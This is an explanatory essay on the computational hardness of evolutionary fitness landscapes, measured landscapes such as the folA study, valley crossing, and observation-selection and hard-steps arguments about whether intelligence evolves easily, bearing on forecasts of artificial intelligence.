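Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks. He assumed they would reach the nearest peak easily. Kaznatcheev questions that assumption, using a class of problems called polynomial local search, or PLS.

A problem belongs to PLS if it has three fast procedures. One supplies a starting candidate, another scores any candidate, and the third either finds a better candidate or identifies the current one as a local peak. Each step is therefore quick, but the number of steps may be enormous. A problem is PLS-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

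Kaznatcheev proves that finding a local peak in the NK model is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. The proof starts from a PLS-complete puzzle with conditions such as "A or not B", each of which scores some number of points when met. A solution is a setting of the variables whose total score can't be raised by changing any one variable. Kaznatcheev turns each variable into a gene and adds a gene for each condition, whose contribution to fitness depends on the two genes for the variables in that condition. No gene depends on more than two others, yet the landscape's peaks match the puzzle's solutions. When K is 0 or 1, a polynomial-time method can find even the highest peak.

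If, as is usually believed, some problems in the class PLS can't be solved in polynomial time, then no polynomial-time process can find a local peak on every landscape with K = 2. This limit applies to evolution even with sex, drift or several mutations at once. For populations that only move uphill one mutation at a time, the result needs no unproved assumption. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points to a local peak has at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where n is the number of genes and c is a positive constant.

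Such long paths are possible because later mutations keep reversing earlier ones. With three genes, each either 0 or 1, fitness might rise at every step of this path:

000 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 111 → 101 → 001

The first two genes run through all four of their combinations. Then the third gene changes. This reverses which changes to the first two raise fitness, so they run through the combinations backwards. A fourth gene could make the whole sequence run again in reverse, so each added gene roughly doubles the length of the path. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) traces this construction to Klee and Minty in the 1970s. In the three-gene example, a lineage could also go straight from 000 to 001. Some later constructions add control genes that make such shortcuts harmful, leaving only the long path.

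A real population could not climb an exponentially long path by selection alone. With an effective population size of 10⁴, drift outweighs selection for fitness advantages smaller than about one part in 20,000. A climb that makes organisms a thousand times fitter can have at most about 140,000 steps larger than that. Almost all the steps on a path of 2⁵⁰ steps would therefore be too small for selection to act on effectively. The population would drift among them and might stall well below the peak.

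The theorem is also about reaching a peak, and a brain doesn't have to be at one. Kaznatcheev concludes that organisms may always have room to improve. In a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, populations were still improving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. A lineage that never reaches a peak could still evolve a very good brain on the way up, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't limit how poor the genotypes along the way may be.

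### Long and short climbs on the same landscape

Even a landscape with no valleys can be slow to climb. Suppose no two genes interact in the way that creates a valley, whichever versions of the other genes are present. The landscape then has a single peak, and a path of at most n uphill steps leads to it from any genotype, where n is the number of genes. Kaznatcheev adapts a theorem about linear programming to show that a population taking uphill steps at random may still miss the short paths. On some of these landscapes, it almost certainly needs at least e^(c∛n) steps, for some constant c. If c were 1, that would be about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and about 10⁴³ for a million.

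Cohen and colleagues study how simple the interactions can be while still allowing long climbs. The table gives the worst cases for n genes.

| Pattern of interactions | Longest uphill path | Shortest uphill path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interactions | n | n |
| Pairs that form a tree, with no loops | n(n + 1)/2 | n |
| Triangles that all share one gene | Exponential | At most 3n − 1 |
| Certain narrow chains of small groups | Exponential | Exponential |

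With 101 genes arranged in triangles, the longest path has at least 335 million steps, but a path of at most 302 steps is always available. Whether such a landscape is hard to search therefore depends on which path a search tends to follow.

One natural rule, which computer scientists call steepest ascent, is to take the mutation that helps most at each step. Kaznatcheev and van Marle (2024), in *Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four*, built a fairly simple pattern of interactions on which this rule takes exponentially many steps. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2025), in *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints*, found a simpler one, in which genes interact only in pairs and no gene interacts with more than three others. It is a chain of six-gene groups. Each group makes the rest of the chain climb twice, so n groups take 7(2ⁿ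 − 1) steps. With 600 genes, which make 100 groups, that is about 9 × 10³⁰ steps.

Many other methods climb the same landscape quickly. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, explain why with a class of landscapes they call conditionally smooth. In these landscapes, the genes have an order in which, once the earlier genes have their best variants, the best variant of the next gene no longer depends on the genes after it. Random uphill steps reach the peak quickly here. Once the first k of n genes are right, selection keeps them right, and at most n − k mutations raise fitness at any time. If the next gene is wrong, one of those mutations corrects it, so the correction takes at most n − k steps on average. The expected total is therefore at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or about 500,000 for 1,000 genes.

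This makes the search tractable but not necessarily feasible. If 500,000 mutations had to spread one after another, and each took 2,000 generations, the whole process would take a billion generations. That is about twice as many as separate humans from the first nervous systems. The actual number of generations needed could be far lower, because sex allows many mutations to spread at once and the bound is a worst case.

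Natural selection in a small population resembles random uphill steps more than steepest ascent, because useful mutations are rare and the first one to survive usually spreads. In very large populations of bacteria, many useful mutations compete at once and the best one tends to spread. So the slowness of steepest ascent is less of a problem for the ancestors of humans than for microbes.

Embryo development suggests how the fitness landscape for brains might be conditionally smooth. Early-acting genes lay out the main regions of the body, and later ones work within those regions. If the best early layout doesn't depend on the later details, selection could settle the layout first. But nobody has shown that the genes for brains have this kind of independence, and a change in a late-acting gene might well alter which layout is best.

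### What measured landscapes look like

To find out how rugged real landscapes are, researchers make many versions of a gene and measure how well each one works. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, varied nine neighbouring DNA letters in *folA*, an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Mutations at these letters can make the bacterium resistant. They measured 99.7% of the 262,144 (4⁹) possible versions by growing the bacteria together in the antibiotic and sequencing their DNA to see which versions became more common.

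About 93% of the versions barely worked. Papkou and colleagues set aside those with no working neighbour, which left a connected landscape of 135,178 versions with 514 peaks. Most peaks were less fit than the original gene. Only 74 were high peaks, which gave at least a hundred times the original gene's resistance.

They then simulated a million populations, each starting from a random version and moving uphill one mutation at a time. Of these, 76.5% reached a high peak, typically after five or six mutations. In more detailed simulations, with realistic population sizes and competition between mutants, 73.1% did so, half of them within about 4,900 generations.

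The high peaks were easy to reach. Uphill paths led to a typical high peak from 69% of all versions, but to a typical low peak from only 28 versions. In Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023), the ecologist James O'Dwyer comments that nobody could have taken this for granted. The high peaks were accessible partly because they all have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the middle position. The genetic codes for these two are also similar, so a single mutation can turn one into the other.

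*On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes* (Li and Zhang, 2025) tested whether other landscapes are as easy to climb. It ran similar simulations on six measured landscapes, including the complete one for *folA*. Populations reached one of the highest 14% of peaks between 32% and 97% of the time, depending on the landscape. On completely random landscapes they did so about 25% of the time, which is still more than 14% because higher peaks tend to be accessible from more places.

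Li and Zhang also compared each measured landscape with artificial ones of the same size and similar ruggedness, which they made by adding random noise to a smooth slope. The measured landscapes were generally no easier to climb, so the *folA* result doesn't require anything beyond a general upward slope and moderate ruggedness. Li and Zhang also corrected a calculation by Papkou and colleagues, who had found about as many peaks as a random landscape would have. The measured landscape actually has 35% as many peaks as a random one made by shuffling only the fitnesses of working versions, and 9% as many as one made by shuffling all the fitnesses.

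Landscapes for the short stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off are rugged too. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* reports 2,092 peaks among about 17,800 variants of one such stretch, and only 58 of those peaks are stronger than the natural sequence. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports more than 2,000 peaks in each of three other landscapes. These landscapes are relevant to brains because much of an animal's development depends on when and where genes are active.

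A small population is not always at a great disadvantage on such landscapes. Papkou and colleagues found that population size made little difference to how often populations reached high peaks. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* found that larger populations generally reached higher peaks in eight measured landscapes, though an intermediate size did best in two of them.

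### Why molecules offer so many ways up

Many different sequences can fold into the same molecular shape. A lineage can therefore mutate through a large set of sequences, called a neutral network, without changing what the molecule does. The new shapes that a single mutation can reach differ from one sequence in the network to another.

Greenbury and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, tested how much this helps. In computer models of how RNA and proteins fold and assemble, they gave each shape a random fitness, picked pairs of shapes at random, and checked whether a path led from one to the other without fitness ever falling. In most of the models, such a path existed for more than 60% of pairs. For naturally occurring RNA shapes of 20 to 40 letters, the figure was close to 100%, although many searches for the longer molecules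 ran out of computing time. In two of the protein models, however, it was at most 1.3%.

To see what made the paths possible, Greenbury and colleagues randomly swapped shapes between sequences, so that neighbouring sequences no longer tended to share a shape. In one protein model, the proportion of connected pairs fell from 67% to zero. Allowing only some of the letters to mutate also removed many paths.

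When fitness is random, a neutral network that borders on more shapes is less likely to be a peak. A network that borders on three other shapes has a one in four chance of being the fittest, and so a peak, while one that borders on 99 has a one in a hundred chance. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* shows that the sizes of neutral networks and the number of shapes they border on are enough to predict ruggedness when fitness is random.

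These calculations show that uphill paths exist, but not that evolution finds them quickly. A short path always exists on Kaznatcheev's landscapes without valleys, yet a population may take a very long one.

Mutation also produces some forms far more often than others. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, compare this to monkeys typing at random. A monkey is very unlikely to type a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if its typing runs as a computer program, it needs only 21 correct characters to produce "01" repeated 500 times. Simple forms need fewer instructions, so more genotypes produce them. In many such systems, the probability P of producing a form obeys

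P ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where K measures the length of the form's shortest description, and a and b are constants of the system.

Johnston and colleagues tested this with a model in which square tiles assemble into larger shapes, as proteins do. Selection favoured all 16-tile shapes equally. About 13 million such shapes are possible, but the 17 most symmetric accounted for about 30% of the outcomes. Real protein complexes and natural RNA shapes show a similar bias. In a model of the chemical cycle that controls yeast cell division, the natural behaviour was the simplest they found and the most likely to arise from random settings.

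This bias helps evolution find a brain only to the extent that a good brain has a simple description, as one with many copies of the same circuit would. But complicated designs are exponentially rare under the formula. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit on a design's probability. For a design that takes 10 million bits to describe, the bias can't replace cumulative selection, though it may make useful changes more common at each stage.

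### From single genes to brains

The *folA* study covers nine letters of DNA in one environment, while the human genome has three billion letters. Many genes that shape the brain also act in other organs, so a mutation that improves a brain circuit may damage the heart, a conflict that a study of one enzyme can't detect.

Li and Zhang note that peaks that no uphill path reaches in a small landscape often become accessible when many more letters of the genome can change. The main difficulty may then be the time it takes to find a better genotype among vast numbers of equally good ones.

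Small samples can't rule out very long climbs either. If a large landscape has no valleys, every small piece of it looks easy, since each piece also has one peak and short paths to it. The landscapes on which random uphill steps take extremely long are of this kind, so measuring a few genes at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, suggests where hard landscapes might occur, from single genes to animals for which learning has drawbacks, but leaves how common they are as an open empirical question.

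The evidence about simple forms is somewhat more relevant to brains. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer generates from a few numerical "genes" as a crude model of development. According to the paper, clear evidence from real development will be harder to obtain because researchers have much less data about it than about molecules.

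### Crossing a valley

When no path leads around a valley, a lineage can still cross it if the necessary mutations occur together. Papkou and colleagues use a mutation rate for *E. coli* of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter per generation. A letter can change to any of three others, so one particular change has a chance of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ per generation. In humans, one particular change occurs about once in 130 million births. The table shows the chance that several such changes all arise for the first time in the same individual, found by multiplying their separate chances.

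| Particular changes needed | Chance per *E. coli* division | Expected cases in 10⁴⁰ divisions | Chance per human birth | Expected cases in 3 × 10¹⁰ births |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 230 |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.3 | 4 × 10⁻³³ | 10⁻²² |

The bacterial column gives high estimates, because it is based on the highest estimate of how many cells have ever lived and on the assumption that each had the right gene. Even so, microbes could make many jumps of two or three changes that were out of reach for the human lineage.

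The two changes can occur in different births. A harmless new mutation usually dies out soon but occasionally becomes common, averaging one carrier in each later generation. Each carrier's birth is another chance for the second change to occur. If either change is harmless alone, this raises the expected number of newborns with both changes from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 0.5 over 3 × 10⁵ generations of 10⁵ births each. A newborn whose combination gives a 1% advantage has only about a 0.2% chance of spreading it to the whole population. So the human lineage had roughly one chance in a thousand of acquiring a particular pair of changes this way.

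A fitness valley is harder to cross than flat ground. If each change alone reduces the number of offspring by 1%, a new mutation leaves only about 100 carriers in total before it disappears. The chance of acquiring both changes then falls below one in a million.

In *Waiting for Two Mutations*, Durrett and Schmidt (2008) analysed a pair of mutations, one that disables a site controlling a gene and another that creates a new site. They found that the pair could arise within a few million years in fruit flies, but would take more than 100 million years in humans because their effective population is much smaller. They had criticised Michael Behe's argument for strict limits on evolution, and he replied in 2009 that the wait would be longer.

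These calculations all fix the pair in advance, but evolution could use any pair that helped. There are about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of single-letter changes to the human genome. If just a thousand of those pairs would each give a 1% advantage, and their changes were harmless separately, the human lineage should have acquired about one such pair since its split from chimpanzees. Nobody knows how many such pairs there are. Sex can also combine variants that are already common, which requires no new mutations.

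The human brain has roughly tripled in size since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, and our lineage has had few births. Unless it was extremely lucky, most of the changes responsible must have been useful or at least harmless on their own, or there must have been many alternatives that would have worked. The path from an ape's brain to a human one therefore seems to have had few deep valleys. Earlier stages may have been different, because the distant ancestors of animals lived in much larger populations and could have crossed valleys that would have stopped a population of apes.

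### Whether the help was an accident

Some of the features that help the search follow from physics and chemistry. Similar amino acids often function similarly, many sequences fold into the same shape, and simple forms need fewer instructions. These facts hold for all life on Earth, so the ancestors of humans didn't need special luck to benefit from them. They may also help explain how evolution succeeded at the kind of task that, according to Rich and colleagues, no polynomial-time method can solve reliably.

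Evolution itself produced some of the other features that help the search. The genetic code limits the damage that mutations do, partly because selection favoured codes with that property. Genes that lay out repeated body parts may also make useful variants more common. These features had to evolve first, but they could then make many later searches easier.

Papkou and colleagues point out that a changing environment can also open paths, because it changes which genotypes are fit. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* models bacteria in which mutations increase resistance to a drug but slow growth without it. With very little or very much of the drug, there is only one peak, and populations always reach it. At intermediate doses there are several peaks, and populations often miss the highest. Changing the dose can therefore free a population from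 a low peak, though a changing environment can also undo earlier progress. But Papkou and colleagues' data don't fit this model, so it can't explain why their landscape was easy to climb.

None of this shows that evolution was likely to have an open route all the way to a human mind. General features of molecules explain why evolution can usually improve an enzyme, but not why larger and more flexible brains remained an overall advantage in one lineage. That depended on the food, predators and companions its members had. On present evidence, the conditions that help evolution improve molecules seem to follow from general laws, while those that helped it improve brains could follow from such laws or be accidental.

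Other search methods would get only part of this help. A landscape depends on which candidates count as neighbours, so a method that changes something other than DNA faces a different one. An engineer searching through computer programs, for example, doesn't have RNA's neutral networks. But a bias towards simplicity also occurs outside biology. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that artificial neural networks with random settings favour simple outputs, and that training tends to find the same outputs. Any method could also benefit from regularities in the world that make partial solutions useful.

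Search methods can differ greatly in speed on the same landscape. On conditionally smooth landscapes, random uphill steps are fast, and so is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but steepest ascent can take exponentially long. When the interactions between parts form a narrow enough network, a method that works through the network piece by piece can find the highest peak in polynomial time, even where every uphill path is exponentially long. That method needs a complete list of which parts interact and how strongly, which nobody has for a brain.

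## Luck, observation selection and repeated evolution of intelligence

Everyone who studies how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. This would be true whether intelligence evolves on nine in ten life-bearing planets or on one in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only in places that produced them. It makes our own existence weak evidence that evolution finds brains easily.

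In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. Suppose sonar evolves on either 1% or 90% of planets with civilisations. A civilisation is 90 times as likely to find sonar on its own planet if sonar is common, so bats are good evidence that sonar isn't very hard to evolve. But every civilisation finds intelligence on its own planet, however rare intelligence is elsewhere.

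Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes that we can't tell apart from our existence alone. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, no such path exists, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces a human-level mind. We need evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as the dates of major steps in evolution or signs that intelligence evolved more than once.

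### The hypothesis that evolution succeeded by luck

Squark's LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design* defends a version of the second extreme. It argues that designing a general intelligence from scratch may well be intractable. If so, evolution would have had almost no chance of success on any given planet, but in an infinite universe it would still have succeeded somewhere, and only people in those places could ask how intelligence evolved.

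Squark imagines scoring every program for intelligence, and conjectures that finding a high-scoring one takes time exponential in its length. The post measures the difficulty by Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, this is the smallest value of

L(p) + log T(p)

among all programs p that produce x, where L is the program's length in bits and T is its running time. A string has high complexity if no program that produces it is both short and fast. Squark guesses that this is true of intelligent programs.

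Squark supports this guess with analogies. A general intelligence would be a "magic wand", since anyone who had one could give it every other problem, and mathematics often seems to rule out tools that powerful. Squark also points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts data by considering every program that could have produced it. If each program may run for at most T steps, the method takes on the order of T × 2ᵀ steps. But people make predictions without doing anything so slow, so the method's running time doesn't show how hard it is to find a brain.

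Human brains changed quickly after our recent split from chimpanzees, which looks like a problem for the hypothesis. Squark responds by dividing the mind into an easy module, E, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard module, H, which contains most of the complexity and appeared all at once by luck. Before H appeared, our ancestors used a crude substitute that worked only for a narrow range of tasks, and E evolved alongside it. Once H appeared, it could use the existing E, which selection then rapidly adapted. An observer who looked only at the rapid improvement of E would conclude that intelligence was easy to evolve.

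Several comments on the post object that high complexity doesn't make something hard to find. One points out that random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, yet anyone can produce one by tossing coins. The difficulty of the search depends on how many candidates would work, as with random proteins. Squark replies that the post uses Levin's version of complexity, which includes running time. That doesn't answer the objection, because a long random string usually has high complexity on Levin's measure too.

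Other commenters point out that evolution needed only a good enough program, not the best. Squark largely agrees, but says a proof of hardness would still be some evidence that designing a mind is infeasible. Another commenter doubts that the hard part came after our split from chimpanzees. When the comment was written, computers could already do some things chimpanzees can't, such as play chess and plan deliveries, but they couldn't find their way through a jungle as chimpanzees do. Squark answers that the existence of a hard step is more certain than its late timing.

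In reply to another commenter, Squark concedes that intelligence might be exponentially hard in general while human-level intelligence remains feasible with the available resources. In that case, evolution may have had enough trials, and luck is not needed to explain its success.

### How much luck the universe can supply

Suppose the observable universe has 10²² suitable planets, each running the same blind search independently. Together they have 10²² times as many trials as one planet, which adds 73 bits to the longest string they could search completely.

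| What counts as a trial | Bits on one planet | Bits on 10²² planets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Births in the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees | 35 | 108 |
| Animals with nervous systems, at the high end | 103 | 176 |
| Neural operations, by Cotra's estimate | 136 | 209 |

The number of planets is very uncertain, but this hardly matters. Erdil puts the number in a cube of space a billion light years across at about 10²⁰ in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. At that density, the observable universe would contain about 4 × 10²⁵ planets, which would add 85 bits instead of 73.

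Both figures are tiny compared with Baum's estimate of 80 million bits for the program in human DNA. A blind search for one particular program of that length would need about 10^(24,000,000) planets. The observable universe is therefore too small for luck to replace cumulative selection. At most, luck could explain one or more improbable jumps between long periods of ordinary selection.

At the mutation rates given earlier, the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees had only about one chance in 10²² of producing a newborn in which four particular changes arose together. Among 10²² lineages like ours, we would expect this to happen about once. So the luckiest lineage in the observable universe might make a jump of four specified DNA letters, while a single lineage could expect a jump of only one. Larger jumps become possible if many different combinations would work.

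This is a problem for Squark's module H, which has to contain most of the complexity of a human mind and yet appear "out of the blue". If it appeared in the human lineage, the limit in the table is about 108 bits, or 54 letters of DNA, and a module much larger than that would require a much larger universe.

An infinite universe removes the limit. If the chance of success on each planet is above zero and the planets are similar enough and independent, evolution succeeds infinitely often. Luck can then explain a jump of any size, but people shouldn't expect to owe their existence to more luck than necessary. Suppose intelligence can evolve by one route with a chance of 10⁻³⁰ per planet and by another with a chance of 10⁻³⁰⁰. About 10²⁷⁰ civilisations would arise by the first route for every one that arose by the second. Even in an infinite universe, a typical civilisation's history should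 therefore contain as much cumulative selection as the fitness landscape allows, and a huge jump is plausible only if there was no likelier route.

### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

Luck may also have affected when intelligence appeared. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains that intelligent life took about four billion years to evolve, and that the brightening Sun will make the Earth unfit for complex life in about another billion. The time intelligence took is surprisingly close to the total time available, since a star's aging has little to do with the evolution of brains.

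In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed an explanation for why our civilisation appeared when it did. If the time evolution usually needs to produce a civilisation is unrelated to how long a planet stays habitable, it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would appear early in their planets' lives. Ours didn't, so Carter inferred that it is much longer. Most planets would then never produce a civilisation, and those that do must produce it before they become uninhabitable.

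*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts Carter's view that our ancestors had to pass a few highly improbable steps, including the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. These are called hard steps, and each has an expected waiting time much longer than the habitable period.

Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that shows how observation selection affects timing. Someone has an hour to open five combination locks in order, by guessing, without remembering which guesses failed. The easiest lock takes 36 seconds on average and the hardest takes 100 hours. Most attempts fail, and we hear only about the successes. In the successful attempts, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual times, but the three hardest take about equally long, typically between a fifth and a third of an hour each. The three hardest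 would still take about this long if one of them normally took a million years.

The mathematics is short. Suppose evolution must complete n steps in order, and that once it can attempt step i, the step has a constant chance λᵢ per year of happening. The probability density for the steps happening at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is

λ₁λ₂…λₙ × e^(−λ₁t₁ − λ₂(t₂ − t₁) − … − λₙ(tₙ − tₙ₋₁)).

If every step is hard, each λᵢ multiplied by the habitable period T is close to zero. The exponential factor is then close to 1, and the density is about λ₁λ₂…λₙ whatever the times are. The total chance of completing all n steps within T is

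λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ/n!.

Dividing the density by this chance gives the density among successful planets, n!/Tⁿ. The λs cancel, so the timing no longer depends on how hard each step was. The dates behave like n points scattered at random along a line of length T. They divide it into n + 1 gaps that average T/(n + 1), including the gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a later paper by Carter, uses this final gap to estimate how many hard steps there were.

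The chance that all n points fall in the first 80% of the line is 0.8ⁿ. If the Earth's habitable period lasts 5.5 billion years, humans appeared about 80% of the way through it.

| Hard steps | Average gap, in billions of years | Chance of finishing in the first 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion |

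Hanson also calculated 21% for seven hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were fewer than eight. That limit is loose, since an outcome with an 11% chance is not very surprising. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) cites a rough range of three to nine. But a hundred hard steps would be almost impossible to reconcile with when humans appeared.

So luck can't have helped evolution at hundreds of separate points. Between the few hard steps, ordinary selection must have been fast enough without luck. The result doesn't limit how improbable each hard step was, because that probability cancels out of the formula.

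Timing evidence also can't detect every kind of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve easily but that most designs don't scale up well. Whichever design appears first spreads everywhere and prevents others from evolving. Most planets would then have a poor design, and intelligence would not appear unusually late on the few with a good one. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) suggests that events very early in life's history could largely determine whether and when intelligence appears. If fast routes to intelligence are much rarer than slow ones, most civilisations would appear late even without separate hard steps.

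### Whether the human brain was a hard step

By Shulman and Bostrom's reasoning, at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If there were seven hard steps in 4.5 billion years and the last has only just happened, the chance that any of the other six fell within the past six million years is less than 1%.

Erdil goes further and argues that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. This doesn't follow from the mathematics, because a hard step involves a long wait but the event that ends the wait may be quick, just as a lock opens at once on the right guess. The wait for a human brain could have begun hundreds of millions of years ago and happened to end in an ape.

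Erdil's argument works if the step could happen only in an animal that already had an ape's brain. If such brains appeared ten million years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for another 600 million, one remaining hard step would be about equally likely to happen at any time in those 610 million years. The chance that it would happen in the first ten million is then less than 2%.

Squark considers a similar test for module H. If another trait that H needed had evolved just before it, H would have appeared suspiciously soon. Squark's best candidate is hands, which the post dates to 100 million years ago. With another 600 million years still to come, a hard step had a one in seven chance of happening within 100 million years of the first hands. That is low but doesn't rule out the hypothesis. A lucky step in the last few million years is therefore credible only if much older animals could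 also have taken it.

### Whether the dates show that intelligence is rare

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, apply a similar analysis to several transitions, including the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They combine the dates of these transitions with prior probabilities meant to include as few assumptions as possible about how long each one usually takes. They find that the expected transition times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude".

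Much depends on the prior, because the dates can't distinguish an expected wait of a hundred billion years from one of 10¹⁰⁰ years. A prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude puts most of its weight on enormous waits unless its range stops short of them. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* raises the same problem about the chance of intelligence per planet, where a prior that is uniform over orders of magnitude has no natural lower limit.

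*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) reaches a much weaker conclusion. It gives odds of more than 3 to 1 that life starts quickly, but only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare, which is close to even and gives little support to either side. Life's early start is less informative than it looks because, if intelligence usually takes a very long time to evolve, only planets where life began early would have had time to produce it.

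Mills and colleagues question the idea of hard steps in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). Carter's argument assumes that the history of life is independent of the history of the Sun and the planet, and that nothing in the environment held evolution back. But if the early Earth couldn't support large animals, for example because the air contained too little oxygen, humans could have appeared late even if brains evolve readily once conditions allow.

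Mills and colleagues propose that the Earth became suitable for more complex life in stages, and that each kind of life evolved fairly predictably once conditions allowed it. Some innovations seem to have arisen only once, but *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* notes that the proposal explains this by causes other than improbability. For example, the first lineage to acquire an innovation may prevent others from acquiring it. They don't claim that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

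The objection undermines Carter's inference that intelligence must be rare, but it doesn't show that intelligence is common. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it can also make the limit on hard steps stricter. Suppose animals with brains couldn't evolve until 600 million years ago and the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left. We then arrived only 35% of the way through the window for brains. If that window had contained three hard steps, the chance of finishing so soon would be about 4%, compared with 35% for one step. So delays caused by the environment make it less likely that the evolution of brains from simple animals needed several hard steps.

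### Two ways of reasoning from our existence

How much we can infer from our existence also depends on an unresolved question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the actual observers in some group, called the reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's own existence is a reason to favour theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

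Suppose ten people wake up in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. One of them learns that their room is among the first ten. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Under SIA, the person initially considers tails 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the room number exactly cancels this, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

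If the reference class is intelligent beings, SSA implies that our existence is not evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all intelligent beings live on planets where it did, whether such planets are common or rare. Someone using SSA has to look at other evidence, such as the dates of evolutionary events and the abilities of other animals.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers would then exist. Someone who first thought Shulman and Bostrom's two extremes equally likely would, after applying SIA, think the easy one about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one. Even if other evidence favoured the hard extreme by a trillion trillion to one, the easy one would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ times as likely.

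The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses that predict more observers in our particular situation, not just more observers overall. We arrived late in our planet's life and see no aliens. If intelligence always evolved quickly, fewer civilisations would arrive late, and earlier ones might already have colonised the Earth. Our observations fit better if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve and does so on many planets but not all.

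Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to learn so much about biology from almost no biological evidence. SIA also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives any probability above zero to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them would become certain that it does. Evolution would then produce infinitely many observers whether evolving intelligence is easy or hard, so comparing the two hypotheses would require a further rule, such as counting observers per volume of space.

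Even if SIA is right, it doesn't settle whether the search was tractable. SIA counts against extreme luck, but an exponential search that every planet had enough computation to complete would produce as many civilisations as a polynomial one.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the argument from evolution to the feasibility of AI. They find strong support under SIA, and perhaps moderate support under SSA, for the view that intelligence evolves easily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats this conclusion. For anyone who rejects SIA, the conclusion depends heavily on the evidence from other animals.

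### What luck would add to the cost of a re-run

If evolution on Earth was lucky, a reliable re-run would need more than Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt quote John Schulman's objection to multiplying that figure by the number of planets needed for one success, which is that running many separate computations and choosing one is much less useful than running one for longer. With more time, evolution on a single planet can keep the steps it has completed until the next one occurs, but it can't use progress made on other planets.

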